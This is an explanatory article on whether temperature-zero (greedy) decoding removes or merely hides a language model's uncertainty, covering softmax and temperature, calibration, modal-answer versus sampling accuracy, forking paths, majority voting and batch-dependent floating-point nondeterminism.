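# Whether deterministic decoding removes or conceals a language model's uncertainty

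## How a language model turns probabilities into one answer

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is called decoding. Deterministic decoding makes each pick by a fixed rule, without randomness. The simplest form is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable piece. Users know this as "temperature zero", after a setting that many services have offered software developers, though several of the newest models no longer accept it.

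A language model asked the same question twice at temperature zero will usually give the same answer. The text of that answer doesn't show whether the model assigned nearly all the probability to one option or spread it almost equally across several.

### Tokens, scores and softmax

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation only 20 tokens long can take about 10^94 forms. No network could list a probability for each form, so a language model computes probabilities for the next token only. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens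 before it.

For every token in the vocabulary the network first produces a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. At T = 1 the formula returns the distribution the model learned in training.

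Suppose someone asks a model which French city a minor nineteenth-century painter was born in, and three one-token answers hold nearly all the probability. The scores are 2.00 for Lyon, 1.87 for Nice and 1.53 for Lille. At T = 1, these scores give probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing a model as a predictor of the next best word, because the model outputs the entire probability distribution and selecting a word from it is a separate decision. One method is sampling, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line of length one. Lyon covers the line from 0 to 0.40, Nice from 0.40 to 0.75, and Lille the rest. Over many throws, each city comes up in proportion to its probability, so a user who asks a hundred times will see Lille about 25 times.

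### Temperature and its limit at zero

Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities before the program draws from them. Because exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, dividing the scores by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities: 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. At T = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power, so Lyon goes from 1.14 times as likely as Nice to about 3.8 times as likely.

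Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The maximum for three outcomes is 1.58 bits, so the painter question, at 1.56 bits, has three almost equally likely answers. The table shows this question under the four settings that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) compared in its experiments.

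| Temperature | Lyon | Nice | Lille | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Rounding makes the third row add up to slightly more than one.)

Sampling at a low temperature is still random. At 0.1, which many people would consider practically zero, the model still answers Nice in one run out of five. The temperature would have to drop to about 0.02 for Nice to appear in only one run in a thousand.

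At every setting Lyon stays first, Nice second and Lille third. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), a mathematical study of temperature, shows that for any single choice, cooling never changes the ranking and never raises the entropy. The paper also describes cooling geometrically, using these same three probabilities as one of its examples. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the cooled distribution is the closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of finding a system in each of its energy states, and where a cold enough system settles into the lowest.

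Greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, is the limit of lowering the temperature T toward zero. According to a theorem in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token as T approaches zero from above. T cannot equal zero in the formula because that would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal note that software offering a temperature of zero usually treats it as a special case and takes the top token. This differs from the limit only when tokens tie exactly for the highest score. The limit splits the probability equally among the tied tokens, while the software picks one by a fixed rule, typically the one that comes first in its vocabulary.

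Changing the temperature does not alter the network. The network computes the scores of 2.00, 1.87 and 1.53 before the temperature is applied, so they are the same in all four rows of the table. Setting the temperature back to 1 would give probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 again. The zero in the last column therefore describes the decoder's output.

When an answer is longer than one token, each token the decoder picks becomes part of the network's input for the next step. Programs apply the temperature separately at every step, but the steps can interact. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy model of two-token texts in which the first token is nearly a coin flip. The slightly likelier first token leads to another near coin flip, and the other leads to an almost certain second token. Lowering the temperature makes more runs reach the second coin flip, so over part of the range the entropy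 of the two-token text rises as the temperature falls. The entropy still reaches zero at temperature zero. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters in real language models.

### From texts to answers

A reader of the painter question cares about the city, but the model might word the same answer as "Lyon", "He was born in Lyon" or "Lyon, France". Each wording has its own probability, and adding these up gives the total probability of Lyon. Doing the same for every answer produces the answer distribution, which is the total probability a model gives to each distinct answer across all wordings. The answer with the highest total is the modal answer. In the one-token example it is also the greedy answer, but with longer texts the two can differ.

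*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses an invented example to show how much it matters to add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing. A model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over exact wordings is still 1.36 bits, but the entropy over meanings, which the paper calls semantic entropy, falls to 0.47 bits because two of the three texts now give the same answer. The paper's view is that a model that splits its probability between two phrasings of one fact is not uncertain in any sense that matters.

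Real models sometimes give conflicting answers to the same factual question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly names G12C and sometimes wrongly names G12D. The paper calls wrong answers that depend on chance "confabulations" and distinguishes them from errors that a model learned in training and repeats consistently. Spread in the answer distribution can reveal confabulations but not these consistent errors.

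Even after different wordings of the same answer are merged, the remaining uncertainty can reflect more than doubt about the truth, because some questions have several right answers. A model asked to name a French city could spread its probability over thirty cities, all of them correct. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, point out that when two different answers both have high probability, the shape of the distribution cannot show whether both are acceptable or only one is true. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect on a version of Google's Gemma 3 model. Correct responses to questions with several right answers scored as more uncertain than correct responses to questions with one, which made them harder to tell from wrong responses. On ambiguous questions, by contrast, the model tended to answer one reading and ignore the others, and its measured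 uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers. The painter question has neither problem because a person is born in only one place, so a three-way split there does reflect doubt about which answer is true.

### Calibration

A probability of 0.40 for Lyon does not necessarily mean that Lyon has a 40% chance of being right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Calibration describes a model's answers across many questions, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

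Aboulalaâ's reason for doubt is that training rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to "this token comes next", which is a different event from "this assertion is true", and a false statement can be a very likely continuation. The logic is sound, but accuracy about the first goes with accuracy about the second more often than one might expect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) took 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped answers that had the same meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. They ran over 650 such experiments, on models from four families and on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered in a word or a sentence,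 and small models did about as well as large ones.

Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer over a set of questions but is right on 60% of them. It would then score better on its training objective if it took some probability away from every wording of the top answer whenever that answer's share was 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that training finds such easy improvements, and have partial proofs and supportive experiments for this. The explanation also requires the text a model learned from to resemble the questions and mostly answer them correctly. If most of that text repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would make the model confident in the misconception.

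The result does not carry over to the models most people use. Nakkiran and colleagues often found overconfidence in base models that had been trained further to become assistants. In one lineage built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between pairs of responses. Step-by-step reasoning also upset calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned first on school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. So when the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples, its accuracy may be well below 40% in one model and close to 100% in another.

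Temperature can also be used to check and correct a model's probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro trace this use to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used an equivalent parameter to test whether a model's probabilities were calibrated. Engineers now fit T to questions with known answers. For an overconfident model, the best value is above 1, which flattens the probabilities. Lowering T to get steadier output sharpens them instead. If 0.40 was the right probability for Lyon, then 0.79 at T = 0.1 is far too high, because lowering T doesn't change the painter's birthplace or the ranking.

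### What "removing uncertainty" could mean

*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), a study of language models as research instruments, states the common view that a temperature of zero "removes randomness entirely". This correctly describes the decoder. It is easy to infer that the setting also removes uncertainty, but "removing uncertainty" can mean at least three things.

In the plainest sense, removing uncertainty means that the output stops varying. Greedy decoding comes close to this, but Hydari and Iqbal caution that on a shared server even temperature zero can give different texts, because other requests in the same batch can slightly change the scores. Repeatability is also a weak property, because a sampler that starts from the same seed each time will repeat its output just as reliably under the same controlled conditions. If its first random number is 0.9, it will answer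 Lille on every run, even though the model gives Lille a probability of 0.25 and the seed provides no evidence about where the painter was born.

Someone who chooses temperature zero for a medical or legal question probably hopes to make errors rarer. Whether it does depends on whether the model's most probable answer is correct. If a model gives a 40% probability that a painter came from Lyon and 35% that he came from Nice, greedy decoding always answers Lyon. That is always right if he came from Lyon, when sampling would be right 40% of the time, and always wrong if he came from Nice, when sampling would be right 35% of the time. Finding out which case is more common requires comparing the model's answers with known answers over many questions.

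Finally, the phrase could mean that the model's own probabilities become concentrated on one answer. More training or a document in the prompt that names the birthplace might do that. Greedy decoding does not, because it acts on the scores after the network has produced them. A thousand greedy runs would all return Lyon whether its probability was 0.40 or 0.99, so to check, one has to look at the probabilities at temperature 1 or estimate them from enough samples drawn at that temperature.

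## What always picking the likeliest answer does to errors

Always picking the most likely answer reduces errors if the model's probabilities are accurate. In a guessing game where one of two outcomes comes up 60% of the time, a player who always bets on that outcome wins 60% of the rounds. A player who bets on it in 60% of the rounds, and on the other outcome in the rest, wins only 52%. People in experiments often play the second way, and a language model that samples does the same.

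The argument is about the model's most likely answer. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to return that answer only when every possible answer is a single token, as in the painter question.

### The gain for a calibrated model

Suppose a model answers a thousand questions like that one, each about a different painter, and always splits its probability 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 among three cities. If these probabilities are accurate, the first city is correct for 400 painters, the second for 350 and the third for 250. Always choosing the most likely city gets 400 right. Sampling once per question chooses the first city 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases. Adding the matching products for the other two cities gives 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, or 345 right answers on average.

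For any set of answer shares p_i, the two accuracies are:

modal answer every time: max p

one sample: Σ p_i²

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, set out the same comparison for classifiers in general. They point out that the usual test of calibration checks only the top answer. The sum of squares also requires the lower-ranked shares to be accurate.

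The first accuracy is never smaller than the second. No share exceeds the largest one, so p_i² ≤ p_i × max p for every answer. Summing over all answers gives Σ p_i² ≤ max p × Σ p_i = max p, since the shares add up to one. The two accuracies are equal only when all answers with nonzero shares have the same share. No other way of drawing an answer at random is more accurate than always picking the likeliest. If a program gives answer i with probability q_i, its accuracy is Σ q_i p_i, a weighted average of the shares, which can't exceed the largest share. On the painter question, accuracy rises toward the maximum as the temperature falls, from 35.5% at 0.5 to 38.9% at 0.1.

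How much the fixed choice gains depends on the shape of the distribution.

| Answer shares | Modal answer | One sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99% | 98.0% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.50, and fifty answers with 0.01 each | 50% | 25.5% |
| 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 | 40% | 34.5% |
| three answers with 1/3 each | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Always picking the likeliest answer instead of sampling can raise accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. The gain is closest to that limit when one answer has half the probability and the rest is spread thinly over many others, because half the sampled answers are then ones that are almost never right. The gain is small when one answer has nearly all the probability or when the leading answers are almost equally likely.

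For the thousand painters, always picking the likeliest answer corrects 240 answers that sampling would have got wrong. It also gets 185 wrong that sampling would have got right, which leaves a net gain of 55.

### Why the output cannot show its own probability

Always picking the likeliest answer still gives the wrong city for 600 of the thousand painters, and a "Lyon" with probability 0.40 looks the same in the output as one with probability 0.99 for another painter.

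An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one of them. Greedy decoding always produces "Lyon", whether the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99 or splits between three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however often the user repeats the run. A single sampled "Lyon" is weak evidence of confidence, because the confident model is about two and a half times as likely to produce it. Two samples give more evidence, because they disagree about 2% of the time for the confident model and 65.5% of the time for the other. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) accordingly treats the consistency of greedy decoding as trivial. It measures a model's "internal consensus" as the total probability of the most likely answer under sampling, estimated from repeated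 samples.

The 65.5% figure is also the sampler's error rate on the thousand painters, because for a calibrated model, the chance that two samples disagree and the chance that one sample is wrong are both 1 − Σ p_i², on average over the questions. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a similar relationship in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds and counted how often the two disagreed on new images. The disagreement rate, which can be computed without correct labels, came close to the error rate. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the probabilities from pooling many such networks are calibrated.

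Kirsch and Gal simplified the proof and confirmed that it applies to any model that outputs probabilities over answers, which would include a language model sampled twice. They also found that checking the model's calibration on new questions requires correct labels, and that calibration got worse in their experiments as disagreement rose, so disagreement is an imperfect guide to the error rate. Two identical greedy runs never disagree, whatever the error rate, so their disagreement can't be used to estimate it.

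Whether the missing probability matters depends on what the user can do with it. Someone who must name a city, and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad, should say Lyon whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.99. But suppose a cataloguer can leave the birthplace blank for 0 points, gains 1 point for a correct entry and loses 2 for a wrong one. The cataloguer should then make an entry only if its chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Writing "Lyon" gains 0.97 points on average when the probability is 0.99 and loses 0.8 when it is 0.40. The cataloguer should therefore enter Lyon for one painter and leave the other blank, but can't tell which is which because the model's answer is "Lyon" for both.

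### How a partial error becomes a permanent one

Without calibration, always picking the likeliest answer may be less accurate than sampling. Let r_i be the actual chance that answer i is correct. Sampling is right with probability Σ p_i r_i, while picking the likeliest answer is right with probability r_m, where m is the answer with the largest p_i.

Suppose a model is asked where a painter was born and gives a false city a probability of 0.6, the true one 0.3 and all others 0.1, perhaps because most of the text it learned from repeats the mistake. If a thousand people ask, sampling gives about 300 of them the right city, while greedy decoding gives all of them the same wrong one. A user who samples ten times has a 97% chance of seeing the true city at least once. That user would also see the false one about six times and would have no obvious reason to prefer the true one, but the disagreement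 would at least be a reason to look the painter up, which ten identical greedy answers would not provide.

Kirsch and Gal give an example with two possible answers, A and B. A is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. Sampling is right in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, while always picking B, the model's top answer, is right in 30%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, always picking B would instead raise accuracy, from 68% to 80%.

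Greedy decoding can also remove errors. If the true city has a probability of 0.6 and a false one 0.3, sampling is wrong 40% of the time, while greedy decoding is always right. For questions with one correct answer, greedy decoding moves the accuracy on each question to either 0% or 100%, so its effect on total accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If a test has only these two kinds of question, greedy decoding scores higher than sampling as long as the false answer leads in fewer than four-sevenths of them, or about 57%. Greedy decoding can therefore raise a model's test score while leaving it no chance of being right on a large minority of the questions.

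The effect of always picking the likeliest answer also depends on whether the wrong answers coincide. If the true city has a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7 is spread evenly over ten false ones, each false city has only 0.07, so the likeliest answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide for two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can write out its reasoning before it answers or skip that step. He drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Matches were more common with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and problems on which fewer than half the samples were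 correct became 2.7 times rarer on average. With reasoning on, a model therefore makes fewer errors for deterministic decoding to repeat every time, but its wrong answers are more likely to be the same.

Majority voting, a common technique, draws many samples and returns the most frequent answer. With enough samples, this is the model's likeliest answer, so voting shows directly how always picking that answer affects results on real questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of a set of graduate-level science problems for one model and on 65.7% for another. Total accuracy need not have fallen, because each problem counts equally in these percentages, whether its chance fell from 10% to 0% or rose from 60% to 100%. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that even when at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's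 GPT-4.1 agreed on an answer to such problems, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Conditions for greedy decoding to be optimal

Real models lie somewhere between perfect calibration and the permanent-error case. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how miscalibrated a model can be before picking its top answer loses its advantage. They study questions about images, such as reading a value off a chart. They assume a finite list of possible answers and measure success by the average chance that the chosen answer is correct. They expect greedy decoding to suit questions about images because doubt about the answer usually comes from missing or ambiguous visual evidence, and rarely from the question having several good answers.

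Their main condition compares four averages over a set of questions:

C_top − E_top ≥ C_sampled + E_sampled

C_top is the average probability that the model gives its top answer, and E_top is the average gap, in either direction, between that probability and the answer's real chance of being correct. The two terms on the right are the same quantities for the answers that a sampler draws. Greedy accuracy is at least the left side, and sampling accuracy is at most the right side, so if the inequality holds against every sampling method under consideration, greedy decoding is the best choice.

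For a calibrated model, both gaps are zero and the condition becomes the earlier comparison of max p with Σ p_i². For the painter question, max p is 0.40 and Σ p_i² is 0.345, so the proof guarantees an advantage only while the two gaps together stay within 5.5 percentage points. The theorem's alternative condition adds nothing in practice, because its upper limit on sampling accuracy is never below the accuracy of the top answer. The condition can therefore hold only in the trivial case where the top answer has probability 1 and is always correct.

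Chen and colleagues tested three open models with eight decoding methods. The table gives accuracy with plain sampling at temperature 1, then with greedy decoding. MMMU has questions from many academic disciplines, ChartQA has questions about charts, and BLINK tests visual common sense.

| Model | MMMU | ChartQA | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 41.1% / 45.4% | 76.1% / 83.1% | 28.4% / 35.3% |
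| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 45.7% / 52.6% | 78.0% / 82.1% | 35.6% / 41.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7 billion parameters | 32.9% / 34.8% | 19.7% / 23.5% | 38.8% / 39.9% |

Greedy decoding also beat the samplers that draw only from a shortlist of likely tokens, except for LLaVA on MMMU, where one of these samplers scored 35.7%. On ChartQA, LLaVA had the worst-calibrated top answers of the three models and gained the least from greedy decoding. This fits the theory, but the theory's condition is sufficient, not necessary, for greedy decoding to be best, and when the condition fails, the theory doesn't identify a better method.

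The condition can also predict whether greedy decoding will do better than sampling. Chen and colleagues estimated it for the smallest model from 200 ChartQA training questions with known answers. The estimate predicted that greedy decoding would beat sampling from the top two, three, four or five tokens, and this held on the 1,920 separate test questions.

These results concern average accuracy. The theorem can justify greedy decoding for a set of questions even if it gets some of them wrong every time, and about 17% of the small model's greedy answers on ChartQA were wrong. The researchers did find useful information about uncertainty in that model's probabilities. Among its five leading candidates, the top one held 88% of the probability on average and was correct 86% of the time. But they had to compare the probabilities with known answers to learn this, and a user who sees only the model's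 answer, such as "42", has neither.

Experiments with a reasoning model complicate the case for full determinism. Chen and colleagues let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL sample its reasoning and then took the final answer greedily. On MMMU this raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.4%, compared with 54.1% for greedy decoding throughout. Accuracy reached 60.9% when they kept the greedy final answer but generated the reasoning by beam search, which develops several promising texts at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is often confident by the time it has finished reasoning. If so, its uncertainty is mostly about which line of reasoning to follow, and a high probability on the final token is little evidence that another line would have led to the same answer.

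### Choosing tokens by estimated correctness

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every token of a written solution. Many decoding methods allow more randomness where the model's confidence is low, assuming that several continuations are good. Li and colleagues argue that in tasks with a single correct solution, low confidence more often means that the model can't reliably predict the correct next token. Sampling from poor options then adds errors, and one bad token can lead to more errors in the rest of the solution. They propose setting the amount of randomness according to how often tokens of a given kind turn out to be correct.

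To estimate this, the researchers run a model through texts with known answers. At each step they record the probability of the top token and the rank of the token that actually came next. In one small model, when the top token had a probability above 0.8, it was correct 91% of the time, and the second-ranked token was correct 4% of the time. When the top probability was low, no rank was correct often. The measure counts valid alternative wordings as errors, so it could exaggerate how often a model is wrong when its confidence is low. But the researchers also found that whole solutions with more low-confidence steps were less often correct.

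The simplest of the three rules takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and samples freely otherwise. The other two allow only tokens whose estimated correctness is high enough. On school mathematics problems, with a majority vote over 32 samples, a model with half a billion parameters scored 38.6% with unrestricted sampling, 40.6% with the simplest rule and 47.1% with each of the other two. An existing method that only cuts off unlikely tokens reached 46.6%, so most of the gain came from removing those tokens. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the simplest rule made almost no difference. On programming tasks, the existing method did better than all three rules for both models tested, because a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts worked, which favors varied attempts.

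The simple rule makes decoding deterministic where the model is least sure. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on competition problems from 2024, the share of correct samples rose from 48.7% to 55.2%, while the average number of different answers among 32 samples fell from 15.1 to 13.3. Part of that fall comes from the rise in correct samples, which agree with one another. Another part may come from forcing the same doubtful token in run after run, which would make wrong samples agree more too. The number of different answers doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

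## How small differences between tokens decide a greedy answer

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and never compares whole answers. When an answer takes more than one token, the greedy answer may not be the model's most probable answer, and its probability may be well under half. Sometimes the top two tokens are so close in probability that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change which one is picked, which is why temperature zero does not always produce the same text twice.

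### How an opening word can settle the answer

Suppose a model replies to a question with a sentence that begins with "In", "It" or "The" and ends in either answer A or answer B. The last two columns of the table show the product of each opening's probability and the probability of each answer after it.

| Opening | Probability | A after it | B after it | Whole text with A | Whole text with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
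| In | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| It | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.315 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.305 | 0.695 |

Greedy decoding starts with "In", the most probable opening, and then answers A because A is more probable than B after "In". Across all openings, however, A has a total probability of only 30.5% and B has 69.5%, so sampling at temperature 1 would produce B more than twice as often as A. The choice of "In" had nothing to do with the question, but it is the only opening after which A is more probable.

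The greedy text isn't the most probable text either. The sentence that starts with "It" and ends in B has a probability of 0.315, against 0.22 for the greedy one. Aboulalaâ calls greedy decoding myopic because taking the largest factor at each step does not always give the largest product. A search for the most probable whole text would return B here, but in other cases it could miss the most probable answer. If A had a single wording with probability 0.3 and B had seven wordings with probability 0.1 each, the most probable text would contain A, although B's total probability would be 0.7.

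Lowering the temperature can change which answer is most likely, even though it never changes the ranking of the tokens at any single step. In this example, B has 71% of the probability at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1, A has 69%, because nearly four in five runs now begin with "In" and most of those continue to A. Someone who lowers the temperature to get the model's most likely answer, B, would therefore usually get A.

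Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found branches like these in the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took one response to each question and, at each position, tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start of the greedy response, the leading answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The name Mia Sara appeared instead at the 34th token, and almost every continuation from there ended in that wrong answer. The model's confidence was about 40% when measured at the first token and about 100% at the last.

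The researchers tested 30 questions for each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in the answer distribution for 43% of the questions in a general-knowledge exam and 27% of the school mathematics problems, but for none of the questions in a simple coin-flip puzzle. Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial. In one mathematics problem, the distribution depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

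With only 30 continuations per branch, some of the smaller movements were bound to be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two eight-billion-parameter models, with 200 continuations per branch, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Most of the apparent fluctuation disappeared. The answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few points, sometimes after a single token. So changing a token in a greedy text would affect the answer at only a few points.

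### Voting on answers instead of tokens

Majority voting gets around this problem by comparing whole answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for problems that a model solves step by step, under the name self-consistency. The program discards the reasoning in each sampled solution and returns the answer a that maximizes

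Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where a_i is the answer in solution i and the term 1(a_i = a) is one if the two match and zero otherwise. The researchers expected this to work because a hard problem often has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while faulty routes are less likely to end at the same answer.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" compared greedy decoding with voting over 40 sampled answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. These models date from 2022, when greedy decoding was the usual method for such problems.

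Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its whole text. PaLM's accuracy was 59.9%, little better than with greedy decoding. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a short solution can outweigh many long ones. After they corrected the weights for length, accuracy rose to 74.1%, almost the same as when counting every vote equally.

How many samples a vote needs depends on how far the modal answer leads. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that covers self-consistency. If a question has n possible answers and the modal answer leads the runner-up by γ, a vote over K independent samples returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

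1 − (n − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2)

In the example with the three openings, B leads by 0.39, and the bound guarantees that 40 samples return B at least 95% of the time; the exact figure is about 99%. In the painter question, Lyon leads Nice by only 0.05, so the bound requires nearly 3,000 samples for the same guarantee, although about 800 would be enough.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared greedy and majority answers problem by problem for two small models, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and Gemma 3 with one billion. They tested each model in a 16-bit version and a version compressed to 4 bits. For each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH-500, they generated one greedy answer and took a majority vote over five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. In the table, "corrected" is the share of problems where the greedy answer was wrong and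 the vote was right, and "spoiled" is the reverse.

| Model | Problems | Greedy | Vote | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
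| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

For the 16-bit Qwen model on GSM8K, voting raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, but it changed whether the answer was right on 22.5% of the problems. Across the eight rows, that share ranges from 8% to 22.5%. The two methods must have disagreed more often than these figures show, because the figures exclude problems on which they gave different wrong answers.

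A vote over five samples often fails to find the modal answer, so greedy decoding may not have missed it in every one of these cases. Even in the example with the three openings, where B leads by a wide margin, a five-sample vote returns A 17% of the time. The winning answer had at most two of the five votes on 72% of the problems for the 16-bit Qwen model and on 47% for the 16-bit Gemma model. Such narrow wins accounted for 80–90% of the spoiled answers. The votes also used samples drawn at temperature 0.7, so they estimate the answer distribution at that temperature rather than at temperature 1.

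Samples from stronger models disagree less. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Voting over multiple samples, 20 for most models, raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0%, and from 80.8% to 81.2% when the models also received retrieved reference articles. Without the articles, agreement between samples averaged 96.7%, where 100% means that every sample chose the same option. When nearly all samples agree on a question, greedy decoding will usually give the same answer as the vote. Voting could still have corrected some answers and spoiled others, with little net effect on the averages.

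### Why temperature zero still varies

In the example with the three openings, the greedy answer depends on the gap between 0.40 and 0.35. In real texts, the two most likely tokens can be so close in probability that rounding determines which one is chosen.

Computers store the numbers in a network with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. A network also performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

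*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the change in the order of additions to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core of the chip to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. The order of additions for the same request therefore depends on how busy the server is.

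A greedy answer can change between runs because the numbers computed for a request can depend on the size of the batch it is processed in. Thinking Machines found that multiplying a single row on its own gave different numbers from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the more familiar explanation, that parallel parts of the computation finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result was identical to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return exactly the same outputs. An individual user can't arrange this, because the set includes everyone else's requests.

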